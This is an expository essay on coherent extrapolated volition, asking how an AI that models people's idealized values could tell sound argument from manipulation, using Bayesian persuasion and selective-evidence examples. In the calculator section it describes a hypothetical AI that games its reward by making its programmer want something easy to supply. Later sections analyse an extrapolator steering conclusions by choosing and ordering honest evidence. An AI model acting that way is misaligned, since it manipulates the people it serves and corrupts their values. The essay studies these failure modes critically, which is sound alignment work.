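# Telling rational persuasion from manipulation when an AI extrapolates human values

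## What is an extrapolation process, and where does persuasion enter it?

An extrapolation process works out what a person would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge or more time to reflect. An AI built to help people, rather than simply obey them, would need such a process because people often ask for things that will not get them what they are after. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004 as a goal for a machine far more intelligent than its makers.

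Related ideas appeared earlier in philosophy. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, lists reflective equilibrium among them. In this method, from John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The account also lists the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which tie what is good for a person to what a better-informed version of that person would want.

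### From one fact to a whole education

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

Yudkowsky gives four accounts of why giving Fred box A would not help him. First, Fred would be disappointed by A and happier with B. Second, he would later regret choosing A but would be satisfied with having chosen B. Third, he wanted the box with the diamond in it, and picked A only because he guessed it was that one. Fourth, he would have asked for B if he had known the diamond was there. All four accounts agree in this case, so we don't have to decide which one explains why A would not help, but they can disagree in harder cases.

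Fred's next question, what the code of a safe AI should look like, is much harder. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and no single fact would give him the answer. He would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Yudkowsky imagines putting him through a crash course that would take years. Different possible Freds would come out of it and write different programs. They would have rejected so much of what his people believe that today's Fred might not recognise them.

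Arbital gives three everyday cases that fall between the diamond and the crash course. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop after seeing a printout of their emotions that showed bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. The cases illustrate, in order, the three ways Yudkowsky would extend a mind: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-understanding.

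Persuasion enters in the Capulet example, where the avenger changes course because somebody talked to them, and that conversation could have gone differently. In the refrigerator example, any honest way of telling your friend what is in the refrigerator leads to the same result, a glass of lemonade.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky hopes to find moral growth of the kind that ended slavery at medium distance, so a process that avoided argument would miss much of what he designed extrapolation to find.

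### The formula

CEV applies this to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky calls his own statement of it poetic, and then explains it phrase by phrase. It is what we would wish if we:

- "knew more": Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- "thought faster": someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well.
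- "were more the people we wished we were": Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
- "had grown up farther together": the process should model people living among other people, and not the person each would become alone in a padded cell.

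These four phrases make up the idealization, the set of improvements that the process applies. The others govern what happens to the results:

- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the process should leave options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%.
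- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires count that the person would want to count. Whether this clause can also sort good influences from bad ones is a large question in its own right.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the process may rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky imagines a machine extrapolating your values by modelling your individual mind, in as much detail as the job requires. The model should approximate how your opinions would change if someone inserted new knowledge into your head, had you sit and think for a year, and let you grow up for fifty years. The extrapolator is the AI that does this. The simulated person is its model of you, whether a fine-grained simulation or a rough prediction. The endpoint is the values or judgements that the simulated person holds when the process stops.

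Yudkowsky wants to frame the underlying question so that approximating its answer is "a question of simple fact". This seems achievable for much of the process. What Fred would believe after hearing a certain argument is a fact about Fred, and a good enough predictor could get it right. But a better model of Fred does not obviously help determine whether the argument should have persuaded him.

### Why "more arguments" needs a proviso

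Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal describes CEV as passing through the whole human psychology of decision-making, or "everything that changes our choices", including moral argument, emotion and the ideas people exchange. But many things change people's choices without giving them a reason to choose differently. Arbital gives the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder children in secret. The fact that you would approve of the murders after taking the pill is not a reason to take it, and more generally, the fact that a process would lead you to a belief is not a reason to hold that belief.

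An argument could work like the pill, because its persuasive force (how much it changes the listener's mind) is a different property from its correctness. Roughly, a correct argument has true premises that support its conclusion, though what that requires is disputed when the conclusion is about value. A process that counts every change of mind will include changes caused by forceful bad arguments as well as those caused by good ones.

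Yudkowsky's later wording accounts for this by giving the simulated person time to consider more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". He notes that some patterns of rotating spiral pixels might effectively take over a human brain. If so, a superintelligence that listed everything that changes a person's mind would include them. The process should therefore respect whatever conditions we would endorse for telling "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds". Yudkowsky made a related point in the 2004 text, where he says CEV may judge some "memetic dynamics" (ways ideas spread from person to person) not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

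So he saw the problem early, but he does not provide a test. Neither text lists the conditions we would endorse, and both examples are easy compared with the troublesome cases, which look exactly like arguments. A spiral of pixels has no premises or conclusion, so nobody would mistake it for a reason, and hardly anyone would defend the TV show as moral education.

One defence is that Yudkowsky speaks throughout of teaching a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate, and never meant anyone to write these conditions out as ordinary code. Such an AI might learn the distinction from examples, much as people seem to. This could work for spirals. It is less promising for the disputed cases, because the teachers would have to label the examples first, and they disagree about those labels. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* contains a similar concession, describing even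 "know more" and "extrapolate a human" as complicated and value-laden terms. Partly for that reason, Yudkowsky advises there against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI.

### Persuading Fred and simulating Fred

An AI can influence a person by talking to them. It can also choose what a simulated version of them hears, and then act on the values that version ends up with. The safeguards for one do not carry over to the other.

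Yudkowsky's strict rule for dealings between living people is that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People are bad at extrapolating each other and much too fond of running each other's lives, so a friend should stop at the point where Fred would readily agree. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents with children. Fred can also protect himself by leaving the room, sleeping on it, or asking someone he trusts.

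The simulated Fred can do these things only if the extrapolator models him doing them, and his refusal can't settle the matter if the process is to reach medium distance, which begins where the present person would not readily agree. If he says no in the first week, he may not yet have heard the decisive consideration. He may equally be right, and the extrapolator will wear him down by the tenth week. The extrapolator has to decide how many more arguments he gets.

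Meanwhile the real Fred hears none of it. Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV which argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, "would hurt us", since people ought to invent their own philosophies and not go asking an oracle for them. As a reason to keep a superintelligence from lecturing the living, this is a good one. It also means that Fred never finds out which arguments moved his simulated counterpart. Opening the record to inspection has a cost of its own, because the simulated future could, as Arbital warns, contain material that hacks the mind of whoever looks at it. The inspector is then a living person exposed to the persuasion. (Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "Last Judge", one person who peeks at the outcome and answers yes or no, runs into this difficulty among others.)

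### Where a persuader can get in

Even an extrapolator with no goal of steering people has to make choices to run the process, and each choice can affect the endpoint.

An extrapolation process must select the facts and arguments it presents. Arbital's version of CEV has people knowing everything the AI knows and considering all the arguments, but no mind much like a present-day human's could hold all that. The extrapolator must either enlarge the simulated person's mind until the person is hard to recognise, or choose what to teach them. In the Capulet case, the avenger hears about the long-run damage that revenge does. An equally truthful talk could instead describe what happens to communities that let wrongs go unpunished.

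The wording of an explanation can also affect the extrapolation. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to predict what this person would ask for after learning about circular preferences and discovering their own. But the prediction might vary wildly with how one explains the concept, in which case Yudkowsky would fall back on something simpler, such as letting them pick from all three toppings at once. This sensible precaution amounts to a small test that rejects an endpoint if it changes with the phrasing. The test would catch accidental effects of presentation, but it would miss an influence that works regardless of phrasing.

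Persuasion can also enter through simulated advisers. Arbital doesn't specify who sits down with the avenger, and Fred's crash course needs a teacher. A process that lets people consult experts or friends must give those figures a manner, a reputation and some degree of confidence. A warm, trusted adviser can make an argument more persuasive without changing any of its premises.

The simulated people also influence one another. Yudkowsky wants them to interact because people become kinder partly through company, and a process without interaction would extrapolate what each person would become alone. But fashions and slogans spread through the same contact, and an idea that spreads well will reach each simulated person many times, from people they like. Requiring coherence does not screen out such ideas. CEV acts where extrapolated wishes agree, and an argument forceful enough to move nearly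 everyone in the same direction produces agreement, whether or not it is a good argument.

Finally, the process has to stop somewhere. If the simulated Fred would accept a view in year three and abandon it in year ten, what he "really" wants depends on how long the simulation runs. Yudkowsky would let the designers vary how far the process extrapolates, and try two different orders of evaluation, in search of a coherent answer. He says this search must stay small, settle for a good enough result instead of the most coherent one, and not force agreement where none exists. Even with these limits, a rule that looks for agreement may stop the process after a catchy idea has reached everyone but before criticism of it has spread.

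### The egoist novel

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that is much harder to dismiss than spinning spirals. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who ultimately care only about their own interests. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that the novel would convert you too. It contains no falsehoods or outright errors of logic. Should the process that works out your real values have you read it?

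You could call the book brainwashing, or a legitimately more compelling view of life than yours that you have been missing. After reading it, you would choose the second description.

The extrapolator must decide whether the simulated person reads the novel. If they read it, they end up an egoist. If they don't, they may well end up an altruist, but the extrapolator will have shielded them from a book without being able to identify any false sentence in it.

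Yudkowsky's four accounts of the diamond no longer agree here. You would look back on having read the novel and be satisfied, just as Fred would be satisfied with box B, and you might be happier too. But you were not wrong beforehand about a plain fact like the position of the diamond. And unless your altruism was never what it seemed, it is hard to find anything you already wanted, as Fred already wanted the diamond, that egoism turns out to be the way to get. Someone who thinks the diamond case rests on Fred's later satisfaction therefore has a reason to count the conversion, but someone who thinks it rests on his mistake about the boxes does not.

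## Can a moral argument be correct, or only compelling?

Suppose the talk that turns the avenger away from the Capulets goes like this: "Feuds last for generations and kill people who had no part in the original quarrel. Causing such deaths is wrong. Your revenge would prolong the feud, so you should give it up."

An extrapolator could check much of this without any theory of value. It could look up how long feuds usually last and ask whether the avenger condemns other families for doing the same thing. It could also test whether the conclusion follows, and it would find a missing premise, that nothing the avenger owes to a murdered brother outweighs those deaths. The argument depends on that premise, but historical records and logic will not settle how much anybody owes a murdered brother.

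Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), where three people find an unclaimed pie. Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Zaire wants all of it. People might disagree about fairness because one of them misapplies an idea of fairness they share, or because one of them has a fact wrong, such as believing there are two pies. They might also attach different ideas to the word "fair", in which case, on Yudkowsky's account, they just want different things. An outsider can correct errors of reasoning or fact, but can't use the same methods to correct someone for wanting something else.

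The boundary between factual and moral claims is less clear than the pie example suggests. Yudkowsky's other example of a factual error is the belief that Zaire has no subjective experiences and does not count morally. Whether Zaire has experiences is a question of fact, though a hard one, but the claim that only beings with experiences count is a moral premise. It could easily be accepted along with the facts without being examined.

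Consistency checks have a similar limit. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *The Moral Void*, recounts a study in which 66% of children approved of the biblical Joshua's conduct, but only 7% approved when the same story was about a "General Lin". An extrapolator could put both versions to one simulated person and ask what justifies the difference. The person might answer that God commanded Joshua, but whether a divine command justifies the difference is itself a moral question. If the person admits that nothing justifies it, they have to give up one of the two verdicts, but consistency does not determine which.

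So these checks don't cover every moral argument. Whether anything could make the remaining arguments correct depends on what value is, and an extrapolator would have to act on some answer to that question.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realism, as used here, holds that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, or would come to think, about them. On this view, a moral argument can be correct much as an argument in geology can. Influence is legitimate if it tracks the moral facts, and a change of mind counts if such influence produced it.

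On this view, readers of the egoist novel learned something if egoism is true and were misled if it is false.

The extrapolator has to know which methods of moral reasoning are reliable, and this is hard to check. We can check a thermometer against boiling water or another thermometer. To check a method of moral reasoning, we would need some verdicts that we already know to be correct. There are candidates, such as the wrongness of torturing people for fun, and an extrapolator could reasonably discard any method that got those wrong. But most methods that anyone takes seriously would pass. They give different verdicts on disputed cases, where there is no agreed answer to check them against.

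If an extrapolator had independent access to the moral facts, it would hardly need to simulate anyone. If a person's endpoint differed from those facts, a realist would have some reason to follow the facts, but that is a different project from finding out what the person wants.

### If the process makes the answer

Idealizing subjectivism holds that something is valuable for a person because that person would want or endorse it after some idealization. A realist could agree that a perfectly informed person would want what is good, but would say that the person wants it because they see that it is good.

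This view removes the independent moral facts that a good argument was supposed to track. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a robot that maximizes paperclips. If the robot's goal is stored in a labelled part of its software, its designers can make the robot smarter and better informed, then check that the goal hasn't changed. Humans seem to have no separately stored goal, only a mix of beliefs, habits and feelings. The extrapolation process is supposed to turn that mix into coherent values, but nobody can check whether it preserved the person's real values, because on this view the real values are whatever the process produces.

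In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should idealize people's attitudes at all. We replace a watch's dying battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as any other, and we would no longer have this reason to replace the battery. Subjectivists hold that our attitudes determine value in the way this second watch determines the time, so it is unclear why anyone should get more information, or calm down, before we work out what they value.

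*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out several answers that Enoch considers, then gives Sobel's own. A subjectivist might say that idealizing gives more plausible results, since people often want things that turn out badly for them. Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to give plausible results, and that the adjustment needs some other reason. The subjectivist might instead argue, as the philosopher David Lewis did, that we ordinarily try to imagine something fully before judging whether it would be good for us. Enoch agrees, but thinks we do this because we assume there is something to get right.

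Enoch leaves subjectivists one response. They can admit to revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and he accepts that his argument does less damage to such a view. This concession is significant because, as Sobel points out, many of the best-known subjectivists had offered their theories as revisions of this kind. Jurjako's *Normative Reasons* also explores this response, using an analogy with colour. A coat's colour may depend on how it looks to people, but it still makes sense to judge it in daylight.

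### What the ice cream test can justify

Sobel's own answer to Enoch starts from a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample. They can also run the test double-blind so nobody steers it towards a favourite. All these precautions make sense. They aim to get right a fact about what each flavour tastes like, and none of them presupposes a fact about which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

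Sobel thinks idealization works the same way. It is meant to give people an accurate understanding of their options, including what living with them would feel like. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it does not, in a sense, want that thing as it really is. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage she wants is not one she could have with him. Informed desires are more truly *for* their objects, and Sobel argues that this gives a subjectivist a reason to prefer them without appealing to any independent value.

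He also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Enoch had argued that only actual desires tie a person's good closely enough to the person. But travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and few would find the resulting desires alien. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right but incomplete. It lets the extrapolator check whether an influence made the person's picture of the options more accurate. Showing the avenger what twenty more years of feuding would be like could pass this test, and so could telling Fred which box holds the diamond.

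Sobel's rationale is much less help with arguments. Suppose a philosopher persuades the avenger that the dead have no claims on the living. The argument may leave the avenger's forecast of the feud unchanged and alter only how much one feature of it matters. The ice cream test has no equivalent, because the testers let people taste the flavors but don't argue with them about vanilla's merits. Since Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes considering more arguments as well as knowing more, Sobel's rationale covers only part of it. Sobel also limits his case to well-being, although he thinks it extends to reasons for action, and he does not claim to have shown that subjectivism can account for moral values.

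A further difficulty, which Sobel had pressed in earlier work, is that experiences change the person who has them. After a first kiss, a person can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. A palate recovers between scoops of ice cream, but a simulated person who has lived through twenty years of a feud and then twenty years of peace has been changed by all forty years when judging either.

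### The calculator and the pill

Yudkowsky used an example similar to Enoch's watch but drew a different lesson from it. The philosopher Toby Ord had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. In reply, Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first calculates the sum of two and three. The second calculates what it will itself display when someone presses "2 + 3", so any answer it displays is correct.

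He thinks human moral judgement resembles the first calculator, and that an AI told to "do what I want" could easily resemble the second. Such an AI might score 20 for supplying 20 units of something its programmer weakly wants, and 60 for supplying 30 units of something the programmer strongly wants. If the weakly wanted thing is hard to obtain, the AI does better by making the programmer strongly want iron atoms and then supplying them. Forbidding the AI to modify the programmer would also prevent it from talking to them, because conversation changes people.

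He proposes instead that "right" names a fixed function. *The Meaning of Right* (2008), an essay from the same series, explains this by comparing two uses of the word "sexy". Its meaning can depend on who is looking as well as who is being looked at, or it can name one particular standard that applies to everybody. Yudkowsky uses "right" in the second way. The function evaluates a situation by whether the child lived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things that nobody could list in full.

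On Yudkowsky's view, a pill that made you want to murder would not make murder right, because "right" refers to a fixed function rather than to whatever you currently want. The pill would change your wants but not the function's answer about killing, just as tampering with a calculator does not change the sum of two and three. Arbital adds that the function is fixed for a particular person at a particular moment, and that an AI could still learn about it by studying that person's mind. If a trustworthy AI told you that you would stop wanting to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, you would learn something about whether eating them is right.

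This handles the pill case, but a careful subjectivist can handle it too, by leaving pills out of the idealization. It is harder to say what the fixed function contains. Yudkowsky includes the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them, so his present values approximate those he would hold after hearing them all. But how your brain would respond to the pill is also a fact about your brain today. Fixing the function in advance doesn't explain why it should include your response to an argument but not your response to a chemical. Yudkowsky answers that "What counts as an argument is also built into the rightness-function." He may be right, but the extrapolator then has to look inside people for a rule that they can't write down and may never have decided.

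Ord pressed Yudkowsky on this in the comments. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that the question Mary is asking includes her responsiveness to those arguments, so extrapolating it may well lead to everyone's pleasure. Ord then asked about a person who would approve of adopting a second set of values, and after adopting it would approve of a third, but who would reject the third set if asked at the start. Yudkowsky was willing to call this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. His point about the Greeks is fair, but a patient manipulator could lead someone through the same kind of chain.

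Yudkowsky said that giving someone a drug is not an argument and that responding to factual arguments is always valid, though he added that the second claim was itself a moral judgement. He objected to defining the endpoint by "all relevant arguments", because "relevant" already assumes the distinction between influences we approve of and influences we don't. He thought that any human who tells you a true fact that affects your morality is helping you, but that this might not be true of a superintelligence searching through enormous numbers of argument sequences. He would not trust some AIs even to tell him true facts, though he would trust others to give him drugs.

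Critics have also questioned whether a fixed function gives morality enough authority. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who observed that other communities could have used their evaluative words for different properties. No standard independent of everyone's attitudes would then determine whose sense of "good" was better. Yudkowsky can accept this about a paperclip maximizer, which on his view computes something other than rightness and so makes no mistake about it. It is more awkward when the other community is your own simulated future, because the reader whom the novel converted can also say "right" and mean a fixed function.

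### Borrowing standards from science

A natural response is to borrow standards of reasoning from fields where we can check the answers. If a way of weighing evidence, intuitions and theories works in physics, mathematics and statistics, the extrapolator could use it for values too. This has some appeal because scientists and mathematicians did not choose these standards to favour any moral view, so borrowing them seems to avoid rigging the result.

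Carlsmith doubts that this proposal works for a subjectivist. Suppose simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth is often simple. That reason doesn't carry over to values if there is no independent truth about them. A subjectivist could then use the accurate methods where accuracy is possible and something else entirely where it isn't. A person could reply that they just care about simplicity in their values, but then the standard gets its authority from that person's attitudes, and its success in physics is irrelevant.

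The theory that only pleasure is good is far simpler than the long list of goods that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher William Frankena, which includes knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure. A physicist who reduced such a long list to one quantity would be pleased, and might treat some observations that didn't fit as errors, but could then test the reduction with new measurements. A moral theorist can consult more intuitions, but has already decided that intuitions may be discounted when they conflict with the theory.

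A realist has more reason to use the borrowed standards, but is still betting that moral facts are simple in the way physical facts are. The bet looks worse on the fixed-function view. Yudkowsky describes human values as "the thousand shards of desire", the untidy product of natural selection, and a strong preference for simplicity would discard most of them. He also says that people rely on intuitions of simplicity and symmetry when they argue about morality. Some taste for simplicity may therefore be part of the function, but there is no reason to expect it to matter as much as it does in physics.

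Mathematics seems a more promising source of a standard of correctness, especially for someone who thinks that "right" names a logical function. Yudkowsky argues that it must, because no physical change, such as rewriting a great stone tablet of morality, could make it right to slaughter babies. Rationally Speaking (2013) discusses this argument and a reply by Wei Dai called "Morality Isn't Logical", and accepts Yudkowsky's example. Dai objects that once mathematicians have verified a proof, they need not worry that someone will prove the opposite, whereas people constantly meet one moral argument with another that points the other way. So even if there is a fact about what the function returns, nobody can check a moral argument in the way mathematicians check a proof.

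### What every position lets the extrapolator check

The extrapolator can still look for false premises, invalid steps and contradictions, and check whether the simulated person understands the options accurately. All three positions support these checks, for different reasons. For a realist, a false premise is a poor guide to the moral facts. For a subjectivist like Sobel, a desire that rests on a false impression is not really for its object. On the fixed-function view, someone who applies the function perfectly to a wrong description of the world can still get the wrong verdict.

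Even correcting a false premise involves a small value judgement, because the facts don't settle whether the person should lose the values that rest on it. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares very little about the truth and would deliberately choose to keep deceiving themselves. Yudkowsky mentions religious believers who might insist that their values must never change. An extrapolator that corrects these people's beliefs anyway is taking a side, although most people would probably want it to.

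These checks also leave much open. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. One person who accepts this might stop buying expensive suits, while another might reach the monstrous conclusion that they may let the child drown. Both have removed the contradiction by valid reasoning, and they may agree on all the facts about the two cases.

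## How can the choice of arguments decide where reflection ends?

What a person hears after Singer's argument may decide how they resolve the contradiction. If an extrapolator follows the argument with footage of a famine, the person will probably stop buying expensive suits. If it follows with a lecture on how much a consistent morality would demand, the person may become willing to let the child drown. Whoever controls what people learn can change what they decide, even if they reason perfectly.

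### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both start out believing that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

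With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty, who make up 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions by designing a less accurate investigation, which produces a report of guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent get a report of guilt, so half of the 60 reports are correct. The judge applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and concludes that a defendant with a report of guilt has a 50% probability of being guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them.

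The judge has made no mistake. Her belief in guilt is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which averages 30%, where she began. No investigation could change this average, because a rational person who expected the evidence to raise her confidence would already have raised it. But she convicts when her belief reaches 50%, so the prosecutor gains a conviction each time it rises that far and loses nothing when it falls to zero, since she would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

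The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants out of 100. With the prosecutor's reports, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70.

A more cautious judge is harder to exploit, but can still be exploited. Robertson studied a version in which the judge minds convicting the innocent more than acquitting the guilty. The prosecutor still gains even when this aversion is extreme, provided that he does not underestimate it. In a simplified calculation, if the judge convicts only when she is 90% sure, the prosecutor can still get reports of guilt for about three of the 70 innocent defendants, and so obtain 33 convictions instead of 30. If he wrongly thinks she needs to be only 50% sure, none of his reports will meet her standard and she will acquit everyone.

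A simulated avenger can be in the same position as the judge. Suppose the avenger will call off the feud on concluding that the brother's death was at least as likely as not an accident, and starts out 30% confident that it was. The extrapolator decides whom the avenger interviews. The avenger would have a 60% chance of calling off the feud after an inquiry designed like the prosecutor's, but only a 30% chance after a complete one. In both inquiries, every witness is honest, the avenger reasons perfectly, and the avenger's values never change. Even an extrapolator with no opinion about feuds has to choose an inquiry, unless it can supply all the evidence.

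Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when a persuader has chosen the best investigation for his purposes, a listener who remains uncertain ends up exactly on the line between two decisions. An extrapolator could therefore try to detect this kind of persuasion by distrusting endpoints very close to such a line. This would catch a persuader who maximizes convictions, but not one who aims for 60% confidence in guilt and accepts convictions in half the cases instead of 60% of them.

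The averaging rule also protects the listener less when the persuader knows more than she does. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies persuaders and listeners who start from different beliefs. If the extrapolator already has proof that the death was an accident, it can expect honest evidence to raise the avenger's confidence that it was one, even though the avenger expects no change on average. It may even be able to predict the result of each possible inquiry and choose one for the result it will give.

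The model is also hard to apply to moral questions because it requires a list of the ways the world might be, with a probability for each. *Bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion of persuasive AI, includes the objection that such a list is practically impossible to draw up in most cases. For the question of how much the avenger owes a dead brother, it is not even clear what the list would contain. The prosecutor's result therefore applies most directly to the factual part of a simulated person's education, though it gives no reason to think that the moral part is any safer.

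### Five reports out of ten

In a review of later work on the model, Kamenica (2019) limits it to listeners who understand how the information they receive was produced. A simulated person may not even know that someone is choosing what they read.

Suppose there are ten reports on whether the Capulets would keep a truce, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each favourable report is twice as likely to turn up when the Capulets would keep the truce as when they would break it, and the reverse is true of each unfavourable report. Statisticians call this factor of two a likelihood ratio. A listener who starts at even odds should double the odds for every favourable report and halve them for every unfavourable one, so after all ten reports she is back at even odds.

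If the extrapolator shows her only the five favourable reports and she takes them for the whole record, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, or about 97% confidence that the truce would hold. Every report she reads is accurate and her arithmetic is correct. Her only false premise is the unstated assumption that she has seen everything.

A sceptical listener could avoid this if she knows that there are ten reports and that the persuader shows only favourable ones. She can then treat the missing five as unfavourable and return to even odds. Economists have a general version of this argument. Sellers with the best goods publish their test results, so buyers assume that silent sellers have worse goods. The next-best sellers then have a reason to publish too, and so on, until only the sellers of the worst goods stay silent. Buyers end up knowing nearly everything, although most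 sellers would have preferred to keep quiet.

The sceptic has to know how many reports the persuader had to choose from. Suppose again that he shows her every favourable report, five in all, and hides every unfavourable one. If he had seven reports, he hid two, and she should settle at 8 to 1 in favour of the truce. If he had forty, he hid 35, and the odds are about a billion to one against it. She sees the same five reports in both cases. The problem is harder with arguments, because nobody knows how many good arguments there are against revenge. A simulated person who has heard three of them can't work out how many the extrapolator left out.

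Telling the simulated person that somebody has selected the material helps only a little, because they would also need to know how it was selected. Otherwise they may discount the material too little and be misled, or too much and reject sound evidence.

A persuader who leaves out evidence may still be sincere. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for caution. She accepts that they are true but keeps them to herself because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes a thesis and deliberately hides true evidence against it that they consider misleading, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

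Breakey excuses much ordinary selectivity. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence about a defendant's past from them, and customers know that salespeople are trying to sell them something. A speaker who is short of time may spend it on the points she considers most important. But lack of time becomes a weaker excuse as a conversation goes on, and it would hardly excuse an extrapolator that educates someone for simulated decades and leaves out the other side.

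Suppose an extrapolator is confident that altruism is right and leaves the egoist novel out of the simulated library so that the reader will stay an altruist. It is then treating the reader as Anna treats Bob, unless the reader has good reason to expect gaps in the library.

Most of Breakey's objections concern respect for Bob, but he also points out that a belief produced in this way is fragile. Bob has never considered the facts about fetal development, and he may change his mind when he learns them. The extrapolator can test for this by revealing everything it held back and checking whether the endpoint changes. The test works well on the truce, where the five missing reports take the listener from 32 to 1 back to even odds. It doesn't help with the novel, where the dispute is about whether the conversion should count.

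### When order matters

An extrapolator that withholds nothing must still present its material in some order. The order makes no difference to a perfect reasoner. If five reports each double her odds and five each halve them, she ends with the same odds in any sequence. This is also true when the reports overlap or depend on one another, because the probability that all ten would turn up is the same whichever she reads first.

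The evidence has to be fixed, though. If she stops reading because of an early report, or uses it to choose which archive to visit next, a different order gives her different evidence. The order must also be uninformative. If a persuader put the most embarrassing report last, she could reasonably learn something from its placement.

Real people can't reconsider everything they know whenever they learn something new, so they take shortcuts. A listener might, for example, ignore contrary reports once the odds reach 4 to 1 in either direction. If she reads the five favourable reports about the truce first, she reaches 4 to 1 after two of them, continues to 32 to 1, and then dismisses all five unfavourable reports. If she reads the unfavourable ones first, she ends at 32 to 1 against. If the two kinds alternate, she never reaches 4 to 1 and finishes at even odds.

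Her rule is crude, but similar rules are often sensible. A chemist saves time by throwing away a pamphlet that denies atoms exist. The order of arguments can also influence people through memory and attention, and experimenters have measured order effects in real people's judgements.

For factual questions, the extrapolator has a standard for correcting such effects. A perfect reasoner who read all ten reports would end at even odds, so the extrapolator could give the simulated person a better memory, or have them reread the reports until they reached even odds too. There may be no equivalent standard when an argument changes what somebody values.

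Suppose the avenger will hear a grandmother's plea for family loyalty and a philosopher's argument that such feelings evolved and have no special authority. If the plea comes first, the avenger may come to see loyalty as the centre of a good life and find the philosopher's argument only mildly troubling. If the argument comes first, the avenger may already distrust feelings of kinship when the grandmother speaks.

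The effect could also go the other way. Suppose the avenger initially gives family loyalty a weight of 4, the plea adds 4 to the current weight, and the philosopher's argument halves it. If the plea comes first, the weight rises to 8 and then falls to 4, but if the philosopher speaks first, it falls to 2 and then rises to 6. The avenger hears both speakers either way, and neither result involves an arithmetic error or a false belief about the world.

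A realist can say that one of these weights is closer to the moral truth, even if nobody knows which. A subjectivist must either give a reason to prefer one order of the arguments or admit that the avenger has no settled view about how much loyalty matters. That admission seems reasonable for a single weight, but an extrapolator that made it for every order-dependent value might be left with few firm endpoints.

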